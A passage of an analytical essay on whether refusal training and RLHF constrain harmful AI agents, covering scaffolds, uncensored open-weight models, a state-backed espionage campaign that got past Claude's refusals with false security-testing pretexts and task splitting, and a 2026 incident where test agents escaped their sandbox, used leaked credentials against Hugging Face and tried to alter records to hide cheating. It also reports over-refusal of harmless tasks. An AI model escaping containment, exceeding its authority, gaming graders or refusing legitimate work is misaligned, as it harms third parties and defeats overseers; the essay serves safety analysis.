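This means that a well-meaning builder can improve one kind of behaviour with a sentence or two but may damage another. It also means that the builder decides much of how the system behaves. Gringras mentions that Rosser and Foerster ran an automated search for multi-agent scaffolds that improve safety and achieved a gain of 79.4%. Someone could presumably run a similar search for scaffolds that reduce safety.

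### Whether the agent has a way to refuse

MOSAIC, the framework in *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, changes a scaffold to bring out a model's restraint. The model makes a plan, checks it for harm if that seems necessary, then acts or refuses. It refuses by calling a special tool and giving a reason, which ends the run. The researchers added this scaffold to GPT-4o and GPT-5 without training either model. The table shows the results on AgentHarm and on a benchmark of prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in text that an agent reads.

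| Measure | GPT-4o, before and after | GPT-5, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful tasks refused | 0% → 92% | 0% → 91% |
| Harm score (0 to 1) | 0.31 → 0.07 | 0.11 → 0.06 |
| Harmless tasks refused | 0% → 19% | 0% → 24% |
| Obeyed instructions planted in the user's prompt | 76% → 21% | 42% → 26% |
| Obeyed instructions planted in tool results | 67% → 27% | 3% → 2% |

The most striking result, the jump from 0% to over 90%, is probably the least informative. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* describes the original set-up as having no refusal mechanism, so the models may have scored 0% only because they had no recognised way to refuse. Three much smaller open-weight models refused between 74% and 94% of the same harmful tasks before any MOSAIC training, and it would be strange if GPT-5 were really so much less willing to refuse than a model with 4 billion parameters.

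GPT-5's harm score also suggests that it was already avoiding harm in the original scaffold, where it scored 0.11 on the harmful tasks but 0.68 on harmless tasks of similar difficulty. An agent that followed every instruction would have had much closer scores. The new scaffold lowered the harm score by only 0.05 because there was little harm left to prevent.

The evidence for GPT-4o is better. Its harm score fell by more than three-quarters, and it became much less likely to obey planted instructions. Neither measure depends on counting uses of a refusal tool. A scaffold with an explicit check and a way to refuse can therefore make a real difference for a well-meaning builder, at least with a model that isn't already cautious.

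The researchers say that these gains don't make the agents less useful. That is true on their prompt-injection benchmark, where both models completed slightly more of the ordinary tasks than before. On AgentHarm, however, the models refused about a fifth to a quarter of the harmless tasks. If a refused task scores zero, GPT-4o's average on those tasks fell from 0.80 to about 0.61, and GPT-5's from 0.68 to about 0.55. Each harmless task in AgentHarm closely resembles a harmful one, so the legitimate work the models refuse is probably mainly work that looks suspicious, such as security testing.

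Before the change, GPT-4o had some restraint that the scaffold wasn't using. But a malicious builder can leave out the check and the refusal tool, just as they can leave out safety reminders from a system prompt.

### Agents built on less-restricted models

Anyone with a model's weights can also alter the model itself, and third parties publish versions of open-weight models modified to refuse less. In *Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents*, David and Gervais (2026) compared four official models with derivatives of this kind, using each as a security agent. The agents did legitimate work, looking with permission for flaws that the researchers had planted in small programs inside a sandbox. Every model attempted each of 30 tasks five times, and a program checked the results.

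If refusals hinder security work, the derivatives should do better at it than the official models but no better at ordinary programming. The researchers therefore added two sets of ordinary coding tasks as controls. Each cell shows the official model's success rate followed by the derivative's.

| Model | Security tasks | Simple coding tasks | Standard coding tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.7% / 14.0% | 0.0% / 40.0% | 0.0% / 37.5% |
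| Gemma 4 26B | 0.0% / 10.7% | 0.0% / 51.7% | 0.0% / 25.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 5.3% / 2.0% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 2.5% / 2.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.3% / 0.0% | 1.7% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 0.0% |

The larger official Gemma model succeeded in 1 of 150 security runs and its derivative in 21. This difference is weak evidence that safety training made the official model a worse security agent, because the gap was even wider on ordinary coding, where there was nothing to refuse. The official model's security runs contained no refusals either. When it was told explicitly that the work was authorised and defensive, it succeeded in none of the 150 runs.

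David and Gervais give an example of what went wrong instead. The official model opened the right file and wrote a plausible report about the flaw, but named the wrong function. The derivative named the right function and quoted the evidence. That looks like a difference in accuracy, and it isn't obvious why training a model to refuse would cause it.

The official model failed to fix a single small bug in 100 attempts at simple coding tasks. That is suspicious for a 31-billion-parameter model, which probably had trouble using the scaffold. With an early, stricter version of the scaffold, the official model failed all 50 trial runs because it kept listing files or sent badly formed tool calls, while the derivative had this problem only once. The researchers then made the scaffold less strict, which removed those errors, but the official model still solved nothing in the trial.

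The other two families don't show the same pattern. Qwen's derivative succeeded 3 times and the official model 8 times, though a gap that small could easily be chance. The alteration to Llama damaged its ability to use tools, which every agent needs. Tool failures ended 124 of the derivative's 150 security runs, compared with 35 for the official model.

This is why the experiment can't measure how much refusal training reduces performance. The people who make a derivative may change other behaviour along with the refusals, and the copies may also differ in compression or prompt format. David and Gervais acknowledge that the pairs aren't clean comparisons. A clean comparison would tune one base model twice, on data that differ only in the refusals, which normally only the developer can do.

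The Llama result shows that a derivative downloaded by a malicious builder may not work as an agent. This is a weak obstacle, because the builder can try another model, and both Gemma derivatives worked better than the originals. No version of Gemma could do the hardest tasks, which were proving that a flaw was exploitable and checking that a repair had worked, but these failures were not caused by refusals.

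### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) write in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that earlier research has shown that people can remove the safeguards from any open-weight model, and that many such models already have public "uncensored" versions. Where such a version exists, a builder who wants a model without refusals may only need to download it, even if the first person to remove the safeguards needed some skill.

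Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI carried out their study before the company released its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. Developers had usually tested open-weight models by counting how often they refused unsafe prompts. This tests the model as released, but a determined attacker would modify it first. The researchers therefore took the role of an attacker with technical expertise, good data and millions of dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch.

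They reduced refusals of unsafe prompts to nearly 0% while keeping the model's performance on general benchmarks. This is stronger evidence than the public derivatives provide, because the same group controlled both versions. It shows that a skilled team, at least, can remove refusals without damaging the model. The assumed budget covers the whole exercise, so it isn't an estimate of what removing the refusals alone would cost.

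They then tried to make the model as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. On average, the resulting model still scored below o3, an OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" capability level in both areas. (In biology, High means that a model could really help a novice trying to create a known biological threat.) OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and agreed that the model hadn't reached High in either area. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored about as well.

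Refusal played quite different roles in the two areas. On one set of questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. After the training, it scored above the researchers' approximate baseline for human experts. Refusal training had hidden a real ability from anyone who used the model as released, but it gave no protection against someone who could retrain the model.

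In the cybersecurity tests the released model never refused, so there were no refusals to train away. The extra training improved its results on professional-level challenges only slightly, and the difference could be noise. The model solved none of the simulated-network exercises without hints. Most of its failures were general ones, such as managing its time badly, struggling with its tools and giving up on good approaches too soon. The main obstacle to a malicious builder making a working cyber agent was therefore the model's weakness as an agent. Developers work hard to remove that weakness for ordinary customers, so this part of the study supports the capability claim.

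The study has limits as an estimate of the worst case. OpenAI was assessing its own product, though an outside organisation, SecureBio, ran some of the biology tests. Wallace and colleagues list several ways a real attacker might do better, including using more data and more elaborate scaffolds. They also warn against judging each release only by how much it adds to existing open models, since a series of small steps could eventually reach a dangerous level. Their result applies to one model from 2025. They expect that, at the current pace, even small open-weight models could reach High, and that safe releases would then need new methods, such as ways to stop users training a model towards certain tasks.

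### Filtering what the base model learns

Refusal training changes when a model uses its knowledge but leaves that knowledge in place. A developer can instead filter dangerous material out of the base model's training data. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) argues that this filtering builds tamper-resistant safeguards into open-weight models. Someone who removes the refusals from a filtered model gets a model that complies but lacks the filtered knowledge. To restore it, they have to find the missing material and train the model on it, which takes more data and expertise than removing the refusals.

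The gpt-oss study includes a less encouraging comparison. OpenAI filtered harmful content from gpt-oss's training data and also cut several biology datasets roughly in half. It did not make that cut for o4-mini, which performs about as well on general benchmarks. Wallace and colleagues removed refusals from both models and expected o4-mini to do better at biology, but it was not noticeably better.

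This result doesn't refute *Deep Ignorance*, because halving the dangerous material is very different from removing it. If a fact appears in 100 documents, halving them still leaves about 50 in the training data. The comparison also involves two different models, and other differences between them could have masked an effect. The result does suggest that a moderate reduction isn't enough, so a developer who wants a strong safeguard has to identify nearly all of the dangerous material.

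Filtering is also harder to rely on with agents, because they can look things up. In the gpt-oss study, most of the gain in biology came from removing refusals and giving the model a web browser. A filtered model with a browser may be able to read what it never learned, although it might be less able to understand or apply it. Filtering is also better suited to preventing some harms than others. A biological attack may depend on specialised facts that a developer can leave out without much effect on other users. The cyber agents needed persistence and skill with tools, which no developer would want to filter out.

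Of the measures tested on open weights, filtering has the strongest case in theory for making harmful systems harder to build, because it would affect anyone who uses the model, including builders who retrain it. But filtering shapes the base model before any training on human feedback, so its success would not be evidence for the constraint claim. If anything, it would give developers a reason to rely less on refusals when they publish weights.

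### Training a model further for agent work

Many builders who train an open-weight model on examples of their own tasks, such as booking travel or correcting code, don't intend to remove its refusals. But the training rewards the model for finishing the job in every example, and no example includes a request it should decline, so a model that loses its refusals gets the same reward as one that keeps them. The usual penalty for moving away from the starting model may not do much to preserve refusals, because it covers only responses to the builder's own prompts.

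Such losses occurred in the *Safety Tax* experiments, where training for reasoning weakened the models' existing safety behaviour. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) cites research that tries to explain why safety guardrails collapse after fine-tuning by examining how similar the new examples are to the model's safety-training examples. It also cites a toolkit for comparing how well safety survives fine-tuning, and a method in which a "refusal teacher" guides fine-tuning when the new data contain harmful examples.

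Harmless training can also create a risk without affecting refusals. Wallace and colleagues point out that a model may gain dangerous abilities as a by-product of training in general science or cybersecurity skills. Its refusals would stay the same, but someone who later removed them would get a more capable model.

The most obvious remedy is to include safety decisions in agent training. MOSAIC does this for open-weight models. Its training tasks include harmful ones, harmless ones, and some that an agent can do either safely or unsafely. The model attempts each task four times, and GPT-4o picks the better attempt in each pair. An attempt's reward depends mainly on how many comparisons it wins, with small adjustments for format and length.

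In one training example, a user asks for a summary of recent research on sound therapy, and the model has access to some local files. The attempt in which the model found a research paper among the files and summarised it scored 2.5 points. An attempt in which it refused, on the grounds that the subject was medical, scored 2. Two attempts in which it answered from memory scored 1 and 0.5. The model therefore learns to rank a refusal below a well-supported answer but above an unsupported one.

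Comparing attempts directly shows differences that separate scores can easily hide. For example, an agent that refuses immediately and one that stops after several harmful steps may both end with a refusal, and so receive the same score. When the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with separate scores, it refused 79% of AgentHarm's harmful tasks. When they trained it on comparisons, it refused 87%.

| Model | Harmful tasks refused | Harm score | Harmless tasks refused | Obeyed instructions planted in the user's prompt |
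|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74% → 87% | 0.18 → 0.09 | 13% → 15% | 55% → 42% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 86% → 89% | 0.09 → 0.08 | 13% → 23% | 46% → 29% |
| Phi-4 | 94% → 88% | 0.06 → 0.09 | 43% → 19% | 19% → 28% |

Qwen2.5 improved on most of these measures. It also got better at ordinary tasks that require several tool calls, with accuracy on one set of them rising from 21.0% to 28.5%. The model became both safer and more useful, so the alignment tax was negative on that test.

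Phi-4 was the only one of the three models that became less safe on these tests, even though the training was designed to improve safety. It had started as the most cautious, refusing 43% of harmless tasks. Training made it far more useful, but it also made it refuse fewer harmful tasks and obey planted instructions more often. A likely cause is that GPT-4o, the judge, was instructed to prefer helpful completion to refusal in borderline cases. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* presents the change as a sensible correction for an over-cautious model, and perhaps it is. But a builder who trains only for completed tasks and never tests for refusals could lose more safety without noticing.

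It isn't clear how much the explicit safety check contributes. After training, Qwen3 used it on only 0.1% of its turns, so something else must have caused its improvement. The check seems more important for Qwen2.5. When the researchers trained that model without it, the model refused 59% of harmful tasks, down from 74% before any of this training. Part of that drop may come from the prompt, which no longer mentioned a separate safety step.

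None of these runs directly tests training on harmless tasks alone, because all of them included harmful tasks and a judge that took safety into account. A direct test would train some copies of a model only on ordinary agent work and others on the same work plus a small share of tasks that call for refusal, and run every copy through AgentHarm in the same scaffold before and after training. If only the copies trained with refusal tasks kept their refusals, builders could preserve a model's refusals with fairly little effort, though each builder would still have to choose to do so.

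## Reports from deployed agents and the safeguards around them

Reports of misuse on a hosted model rarely separate the effect of tuning from the effects of the host's other safeguards. The published cases also aren't a representative sample, because companies can report only the misuse they notice and journalists prefer dramatic stories. But these cases involve builders with their own aims, scaffolds and budgets, who are absent from the experiments.

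### ChaosGPT and the paperclip agent

ChaosGPT, which appeared in April 2023, was a version of Auto-GPT instructed to destroy humanity, establish global dominance and attain immortality. According to Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to ‘Destroy Humanity’*, it searched the web for the most destructive weapon, identified a Soviet nuclear bomb tested in 1961, and planned to attract followers interested in such weapons. It had no effect beyond posting two tweets from an account with 19 followers.

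The model in the main loop went along with all of this. The only clear refusal came from a second agent, running on GPT-3.5, which ChaosGPT started to do more research on weapons. The second agent answered that it was focused only on peace. ChaosGPT then planned to deceive it and tell it to ignore its programming, but that didn't work, so ChaosGPT went back to searching by itself. The main loop also showed a fainter sign of restraint, planning to manipulate people only by legal means, according to The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI*.

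The Decoder reported that the main loop also ran on GPT-3.5. If so, the same tuned model accepted the goal in one prompt and refused to help with it in another. The main prompt assigned it the role of a "destructive, power-hungry, manipulative AI", which may have made the exercise look like fiction. The refusal therefore seems to have depended on how the scaffold phrased the request.

ChaosGPT could do without the one helper that refused. Its incompetence explains its harmlessness much better than the refusal does. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #2*, ChaosGPT had neither the intelligence nor the means to operate dangerous weapons.

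Max H's question about Order-GPT and Chaos-GPT requires a comparison with benign agents, which were hardly doing better. In *On AutoGPT*, the blogger thezvi wrote that Auto-GPT had so far accomplished "absolutely nothing", then conceded that some people found it useful for market research. Auto-GPT strayed from its tasks, got stuck in loops and left work unfinished.

Another story from the same weeks seems to support the constraint claim. Somebody reportedly gave an agent the goal of the paperclip maximiser, a hypothetical AI that uses up the Earth's resources because its only goal is to make paperclips. The agent reportedly recognised the danger and switched to researching alignment. The story came second-hand from a forum commenter who had forgotten its source and guessed that the agent was BabyAGI, a simpler program than Auto-GPT.

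*BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm* (Kahn, 2023) explains that the original BabyAGI didn't execute its own responses, so if the guess is right, "switching to alignment research" would only have meant writing down different tasks. The story may also have grown out of fiction. *Optimality is the tiger and annoying the user is its teeth* includes an invented log of a paperclip agent that also tries to solve its own alignment problem. ChatGPT wrote the log after some trial and error with the prompts.

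Even a well-documented version would be hard to interpret. People who write about paperclip maximisers nearly always also write about alignment, so a base model might make the same switch just by predicting the next words. A better test would compare how a base model and its tuned version respond to an equally dangerous goal with no such literature, such as making as many drawing pins as possible.

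The Center for AI Safety drew a different lesson from ChaosGPT, and that lesson has held up better. Once AI systems can cause severe harm, only one person needs to ask them to. A constraint that stops most malicious builders is therefore not enough for harms of that size.

### An espionage campaign through a hosted model

By 2025, malicious builders had much more capable agents. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group it called GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

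Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, from surveying the targets' systems to sorting the stolen data. The human operators chose the targets and approved the major steps. In one example, the model worked for one to four hours, and a person then reviewed the results for two to ten minutes.

Claude's training did hinder the operators, who had to persuade the model to take part. They claimed to work for legitimate security companies and said the attacks were defensive tests. Their framework also divided each attack into small technical tasks that looked harmless in isolation, and hid the overall purpose from the model.

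It isn't clear how much effort the operators spent overcoming Claude's reluctance. Anthropic doesn't report how many requests Claude refused or how long the operators took to find a story that worked. Splitting the work into small tasks isn't good evidence of extra effort, because almost any program that runs many agents in parallel would do the same. The false identity is better evidence, because its only obvious purpose was to overcome the model's reluctance. But lying takes little effort, and a group with a state's resources could have done something much harder.

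Claude's mistakes also hindered the group. It often overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up, such as login details that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The capability claim fits this case well, because tuning is supposed to make a model more truthful. Every honest customer wants that improvement, and it would also have removed one of the attackers' main problems.

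The campaign ended because Anthropic, which hosted the model, detected the sustained activity. Over the next ten days it investigated, closed accounts as it identified them and notified the victims. It could have done all of this with a helpful-only model. The bans came too late to prevent the successful intrusions, and there was evidence that the group had already passed its access to the victims' systems on to other teams, who could keep using it after the Claude accounts were closed. Anthropic would have had no accounts to close if the group had run an open-weight model on its own computers.

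Most of these details come only from Anthropic, which was assessing its own product. It could see only what happened on Claude, and it can't count the campaigns it missed. There is also no comparison with a helpful-only model. The case rules out a strong form of the constraint claim, that tuning prevents a skilled customer from using a model for serious harm. Tuning may still make such a customer work somewhat harder, which is a weaker form of the claim, but nobody knows how much harder.

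### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had asked them to. OpenAI reconstructed the events in a technical report the following month. Two staff from the research organisation METR and a researcher from Redwood Research also spent a total of six days at OpenAI for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), mostly studying the period from July 7 to 13.

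The agents were taking ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. They were supposed to hack, but only the targets in the test. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full ability, so it turned off the classifiers that block dangerous cybersecurity requests in its products. The agents also ran without the products' system prompts or "auto-review", in which another model checks risky actions before they happen. According to Forrester's *An AI Security Facepalm*, the models were also less likely to refuse cybersecurity requests, and OpenAI relied on the isolated environment to make up for that.

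An internal research model did most of the damage. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents, and never intended to release it. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI's customers use, took part on a smaller scale. Both ran without their usual safeguards, so the incident doesn't show that an ordinary product with its refusals intact would have done the same.

This incident is better evidence about well-meaning builders whose agents exceed their instructions. OpenAI wanted to know whether its models could solve the exercises themselves, but the agents looked for the solutions elsewhere and inferred that Hugging Face might have them. They used flaws in Hugging Face's software and login credentials that other people had left exposed online to run code on 41 of its production servers and download four private code repositories.

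Impossible tasks seem to have been an important cause. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, and no model has ever solved 198 of them. Those 198 make up only 22% of the test, but they accounted for 93% of the tasks that came up on an unauthorised message board the agents had improvised. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely as a solved one to appear there. Agents were also more likely to use the board the longer they were allowed to work. (A task that no model has solved may still have a solution, but for these agents the difference hardly mattered.)

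### What training had rewarded

OpenAI then searched its earlier training runs and found that it had rewarded similar behaviour. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library that it could test but not read. The agent found a flaw that gave it access to the original, copied the library, and got a positive reward. In another, the agent had to publish a post that showed a particular update time, but the website had no way to set the time. The agent gave itself administrator rights, changed the time, and was also rewarded. This kind of probing became more common over a training run that contributed to the research model.

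In both tasks, the reward depended on the result, which helps explain the agents' conduct. But training on checked results differs from training on human preferences, so the incident is only indirect evidence about RLHF in the strict sense. RLHF would have helped only if the raters judged the agents' actions as well as their results. A rater who read the agent's whole record might have marked it down for breaking into the website, but one who saw only the finished post would probably have approved it, as the automatic check did.

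The reduced refusals can't be the whole explanation either. On May 8, two months before the attack, an agent in a training run had to complete a spreadsheet that referred to some online documents. It had no internet access, so it tried to gain access by attacking a shared software service, but failed. The spreadsheet request contained nothing a model should refuse. The agent should have reported that it couldn't finish the job, and a model can be very good at refusing harmful requests without having learned to report when it can't finish a job.

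After the incident, OpenAI built a test to measure how often agents working on ExploitGym attack systems outside their assignment. It reported that using the scaffold and system prompt from one of its products could reduce the rate by a factor of more than 100. The result is preliminary, and OpenAI attributes it to ChatGPT's scaffold in one passage and to that of its coding agent Codex in another. The word "could" also leaves the average effect unclear, and because the scaffold and prompt changed together, it isn't clear which mattered more.

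Still, a hundredfold difference without retraining the model strongly supports the view that safety depends on deployment. It also gives some support to tuning, because a system prompt restrains an agent only if the model has learned to follow instructions. A raw base model might not follow the same rules. So instruction-following, which helps any builder make a capable agent, also gives a well-meaning builder a way to restrain one without retraining it.

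### Separating refusals from the other safeguards

The two incidents had almost opposite sets of safeguards.

| Safeguard | GTG-1002 | Hugging Face incident |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | In place; the operators got round it with a false story | Reduced for cybersecurity |
| Classifiers | In use; Anthropic improved them afterwards | Off |
| Monitoring | Detected the campaign after it had begun | Raised an alert two weeks before the attack |
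| Account bans | Ended the group's known access to Claude | Not applicable, as OpenAI ran the agents |
| Isolated environment | None | In place; the agents escaped |

OpenAI's monitoring had worked. On June 27 a security tool alerted staff to suspicious activity, which they traced to ExploitGym agents and the message board, but they decided the test could continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) focuses on this episode. OpenAI also ran auto-review on records of the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record tested. That is encouraging, although staff had also been warned in June and let the agents continue.

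Neither case is enough to calculate how much refusal training contributes, because that depends on the other safeguards in place. Suppose 100 customers attempt the same harmful task under each of four conditions. The numbers, which are invented, show how many succeed.

| | Without classifiers | With classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only model | 80 | 10 |
| Model with refusal training | 40 | 8 |

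Refusal training stops 40 of the 100 customers when there are no classifiers, but only two when there are. The two safeguards overlap because both catch blunt requests and miss well-disguised ones. A company with good classifiers could therefore truthfully report that refusal training adds very little to its service, even though the same training would halve the number of successes for a builder who runs the model without classifiers.

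Classifiers can also hide the effect of refusal training. OpenAI describes systems that block potentially dangerous cybersecurity tasks before they reach its models, so a blocked request doesn't show whether the model would have refused it.

Anthropic releases one model with different safeguards for different users, as Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, and OpenAI does the same through its access tiers for GPT-6 Astra. This practice reflects the role of deployment in safety, since there would be no reason to treat users differently if safety were entirely a property of the model. But comparing tiers measures the value of refusal training only if the tiers differ only in that training. If they differ in their classifiers, the comparison is between columns of the table above and doesn't test the constraint claim, which is about the rows.

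The aftermath of the Hugging Face attack shows why a company might want tiers. Forrester reports that commercial models refused to analyse the attacker's commands when Hugging Face investigated the break-in. SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* (2026) points out the irony that the kind of safeguard OpenAI had loosened for the attacking models then obstructed the victim's clean-up. An attacker's commands look the same whether the attacker or the victim pastes them into a prompt, so a model that relies only on the text will either refuse some victims or help some attackers.

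GTG-1002 exploited the opposite mistake. Its operators said they worked for security companies, and Claude could not check this. The company that hosts a model can, at least in principle, verify who holds an account before relaxing any safeguards. Access then depends on evidence from outside the prompt instead of a claim within it. However, a spy may still pass the checks or steal a verified account.

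### The argument for enforcement outside the model

*Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (Li and Zhao, 2026) generalizes this problem by dividing safety into two kinds according to where the harm lies. If a model writes instructions for a weapon, the harm is in the text, so the model can prevent it by not writing them. If an agent deletes a user's account, the harm depends on whether the user authorized the deletion, and the command may be identical either way.

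They conclude that refusal training is suitable for text and that applying it to actions is a category error. In their notation, an action *a* exercises some authority, auth(*a*), and the user has granted some authority, *A*. A safe action has to meet three conditions:

$$S^*(a)=C(a)\land R(a)\land B(a)$$

C(*a*), competence, means that the action achieves what the user intended. R(*a*), restraint, means that auth(*a*) lies within *A*. B(*a*), resistance, means that the action doesn't carry out a malicious request or an instruction planted in a document or a tool's results.

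Suppose a user asks an agent to tidy one folder, and the agent can use either a tool that works only in that folder or one that can access the whole account. Either tool gets the job done, and the agent refuses nothing in either case, so a test that counts only refusals would score the two choices the same. But an agent that picks the account-wide tool uses far more authority than the user granted, and a small mistake could do much more damage.

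Li and Zhao interpret three earlier studies as evidence for their view. In one, models given extra training to resist planted instructions failed at the first step of 47% to 77% of harmless multi-step tasks, compared with 3% for the same models without the training. They were also easier to fool with attacks that avoided the usual warning words. When a planted instruction presented deleting an account as part of a quality test, the original model refused, while the specially trained one complied with 78% of such attacks.

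Another of the studies examined leading models without any such training and found that they kept to the least authority necessary in under 15% of requests. Convenience seems to explain much of this. A narrow tool usually requires the agent to specify a folder or an account, whereas a broad one needs fewer details and is easier to call. (The remaining study found that defences against planted instructions had learned superficial features of the wording, so that a single suspicious word could raise the rate of false refusals by up to 50%.)

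Li and Zhao conclude that safety training can make a model less safe, and that no training on inputs and outputs can teach safe action, because the user's intent and the limits of the agent's authority aren't in the model's input. They suggest putting the limits outside the model. The agent would propose each action, and a separate program, given what the user has authorised, would allow it, narrow it or ask a person. With that program in place, they argue, developers could remove the defensive training and recover the abilities lost to it.

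The evidence for the first conclusion is good but limited. The account-deletion attacks clearly show training that backfired, but the training was against planted instructions. Li and Zhao exclude RLHF from their criticism because they regard it as a legitimate tool for harmful text. Their argument therefore supports the view that restraint learned in chat won't reliably carry over to agents, as the experiments with tool calls also suggested, but it doesn't show that RLHF makes agents more dangerous.

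The second conclusion is too strong. In the account-deletion example, the original model refused, so some useful restraint was already in its weights. Li and Zhao themselves refer to the judgement the model had before the extra training removed it. The argument also assumes that the model has no information about what the user has authorised, but a builder can often supply it with one sentence in the system prompt, such as "You may delete files in this folder only." OpenAI's hundredfold reduction came partly or wholly from instructions of this kind.

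Sometimes nobody has worked out what the agent may do. A user who asks for help with a house move probably hasn't considered whether the agent may cancel the broadband. An outside program can't enforce a limit that nobody has set. Li and Zhao list how to specify authority for open-ended tasks as an open question. The program's advantage is that it applies a rule mechanically once there is one, so clever wording in a web page won't create an exception.

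Malicious builders are a further difficulty because Li and Zhao define restraint by what the user has authorised. In the GTG-1002 campaign, the operators personally authorised the move from surveying their targets to attacking them. An agent that never exceeded their wishes would have been more useful to them for spying. The condition on resistance covers malicious requests, but a malicious builder who controls the checking program can leave that check out. Only someone else, such as the company hosting the model, can enforce limits against the builder, and the host usually doesn't know what authority the builder has over the systems the agent touches.

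### When the outside limits fail

In one respect, the ExploitGym test resembled the arrangement that Li and Zhao recommend, because OpenAI had reduced the restraint inside the models and relied on limits outside them. On July 9, the network controls blocked an agent's attempt to reach the internet, but the agent got around them through a previously unknown flaw in the service that supplied software packages.

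Li and Zhao could fairly reply that OpenAI's set-up was a poor example of least privilege. Many agents shared one set of login details for that service, and the service could fetch material from the internet. No program compared each action with a list of what the agent was allowed to do. A stricter boundary would probably have held for longer. But a checking program is also software, and a capable agent may find flaws in it. After the incident, OpenAI advised using several independent controls and assuming that any one of them can fail.

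The models' dispositions then matter because they determine how often agents try to cross the boundary. If the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one escape follows the same formula as pass@k.

Suppose an attempt to escape succeeds once in 10,000 times. If 1,000 agents make 50 attempts each, the probability of at least one escape is over 99%. It falls to about 5% if better training or a better system prompt cuts the number of attempts by a factor of 100, or if the boundary is made 100 times harder to break. On this simple model, there is no reason in principle to prefer safety outside the model to safety inside it, and a builder should improve whichever is easier to improve.

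Real attempts aren't independent. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents shared credentials and techniques on their message board, so one agent's success helped the others. On July 19, agents running on a different internal model regained administrator access to the software service using material that earlier agents had left behind. After one breach, the next attempt may be far more likely to succeed, which makes agents that don't make the first attempt more valuable.

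Agents can also interfere with the checks on them. OpenAI found that its models had sometimes tried to erase or alter their records to hide cheating from the automatic graders. None of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors used, and there was little sign of attempts to mislead human reviewers. But the same models had learned in training that getting round a restriction could earn a reward.

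## The historical argument: did RLHF research speed up AI development?

The evidence so far concerns builders who already have a tuned model or could make one. Critics also object to the original research on RLHF. Many of the people who developed it did so because they worried about dangerous AI, but the critics say they sped up its development. If the critics are right, RLHF made capable systems easier to build for the whole industry as well as for individual builders.

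Judging whether RLHF research sped up AI development requires comparing what happened with what would have happened if safety researchers had left RLHF alone, which nobody can observe. RLHF could be extremely useful to builders even if its early developers made little difference, because somebody else might have developed it a few months later. The early developers' effect depends on how much earlier RLHF arrived because of their work, and on what followed from that head start.

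### Christiano's defence

Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 and defended that work in 2023, soon after the launch of ChatGPT. He had expected that the simplest workable way to align AI would be to have people judge a model's actions by their likely consequences and train the model towards the actions they liked. He also expected the basic version to run into trouble, because people can't evaluate everything and a model might behave well only until it had a chance to do otherwise. But before 2017, most machine-learning researchers he talked to thought training on expensive human judgements was impractical for more mundane reasons, so they weren't interested in these deeper problems.

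He therefore wanted to build the basic solution, RLHF, first. It is hard to interest people in a speculative flaw of RLHF if nobody has built RLHF or seen the flaw, especially while models still misbehave in ordinary ways that RLHF would fix. Building RLHF also tests predictions about how it will fail.

Later methods would need the same parts. In debate, for example, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a human judge picks the winner. Like RLHF, debate requires a way to train a model on judgements that are costly to collect.

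Christiano didn't think the work had much of a downside. He expected RLHF to become more important commercially over time, but the more important it became, the more certain it was that somebody would develop it. In 2023 he still considered it "just not that important to the bottom line", because training on good examples worked nearly as well.

He also thought that a delay would lead to faster progress later. If developers had avoided RLHF, their models would have had much the same underlying abilities but would have looked less impressive. People would have underestimated AI for longer, then invested more abruptly once they noticed. Christiano would rather the first training runs capable of transforming society cost $10 billion than $1 billion, since low spending leaves more room for a sudden increase. He expected most of the effective safety work to happen when researchers have systems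 close to being dangerous, so gaining a month early would not make up for losing one later. He expected these effects to cancel most of the benefit of a delay.

This argument works best if only the amount of unspent money changes during the delay. If governments used the time to write rules, or safety research grew steadily, a later surge in investment wouldn't undo those gains. Christiano doesn't calculate how much of the benefit would disappear.

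He doesn't defend all work on RLHF either. He rejects any "vague association" between progress on RLHF and progress on alignment, and says researchers need to argue that their work addresses an important failure. He was particularly interested in getting correct answers where human judges can't easily check them, in preventing failures too rare to show up in the training data, and in cases where a model seems to have information that it leaves out of its answers to users.

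The benefits have come more slowly than Christiano hoped. In the discussion that followed, he said the strongest argument against the value of his work was that most of the planned follow-up methods didn't work well with GPT-3. They seemed to start working only with later models, so researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF. He had expected interesting results from debate, and from splitting tasks into parts, with models the size of Curie, one of the smaller versions of GPT-3, but he was off by about two orders of magnitude.

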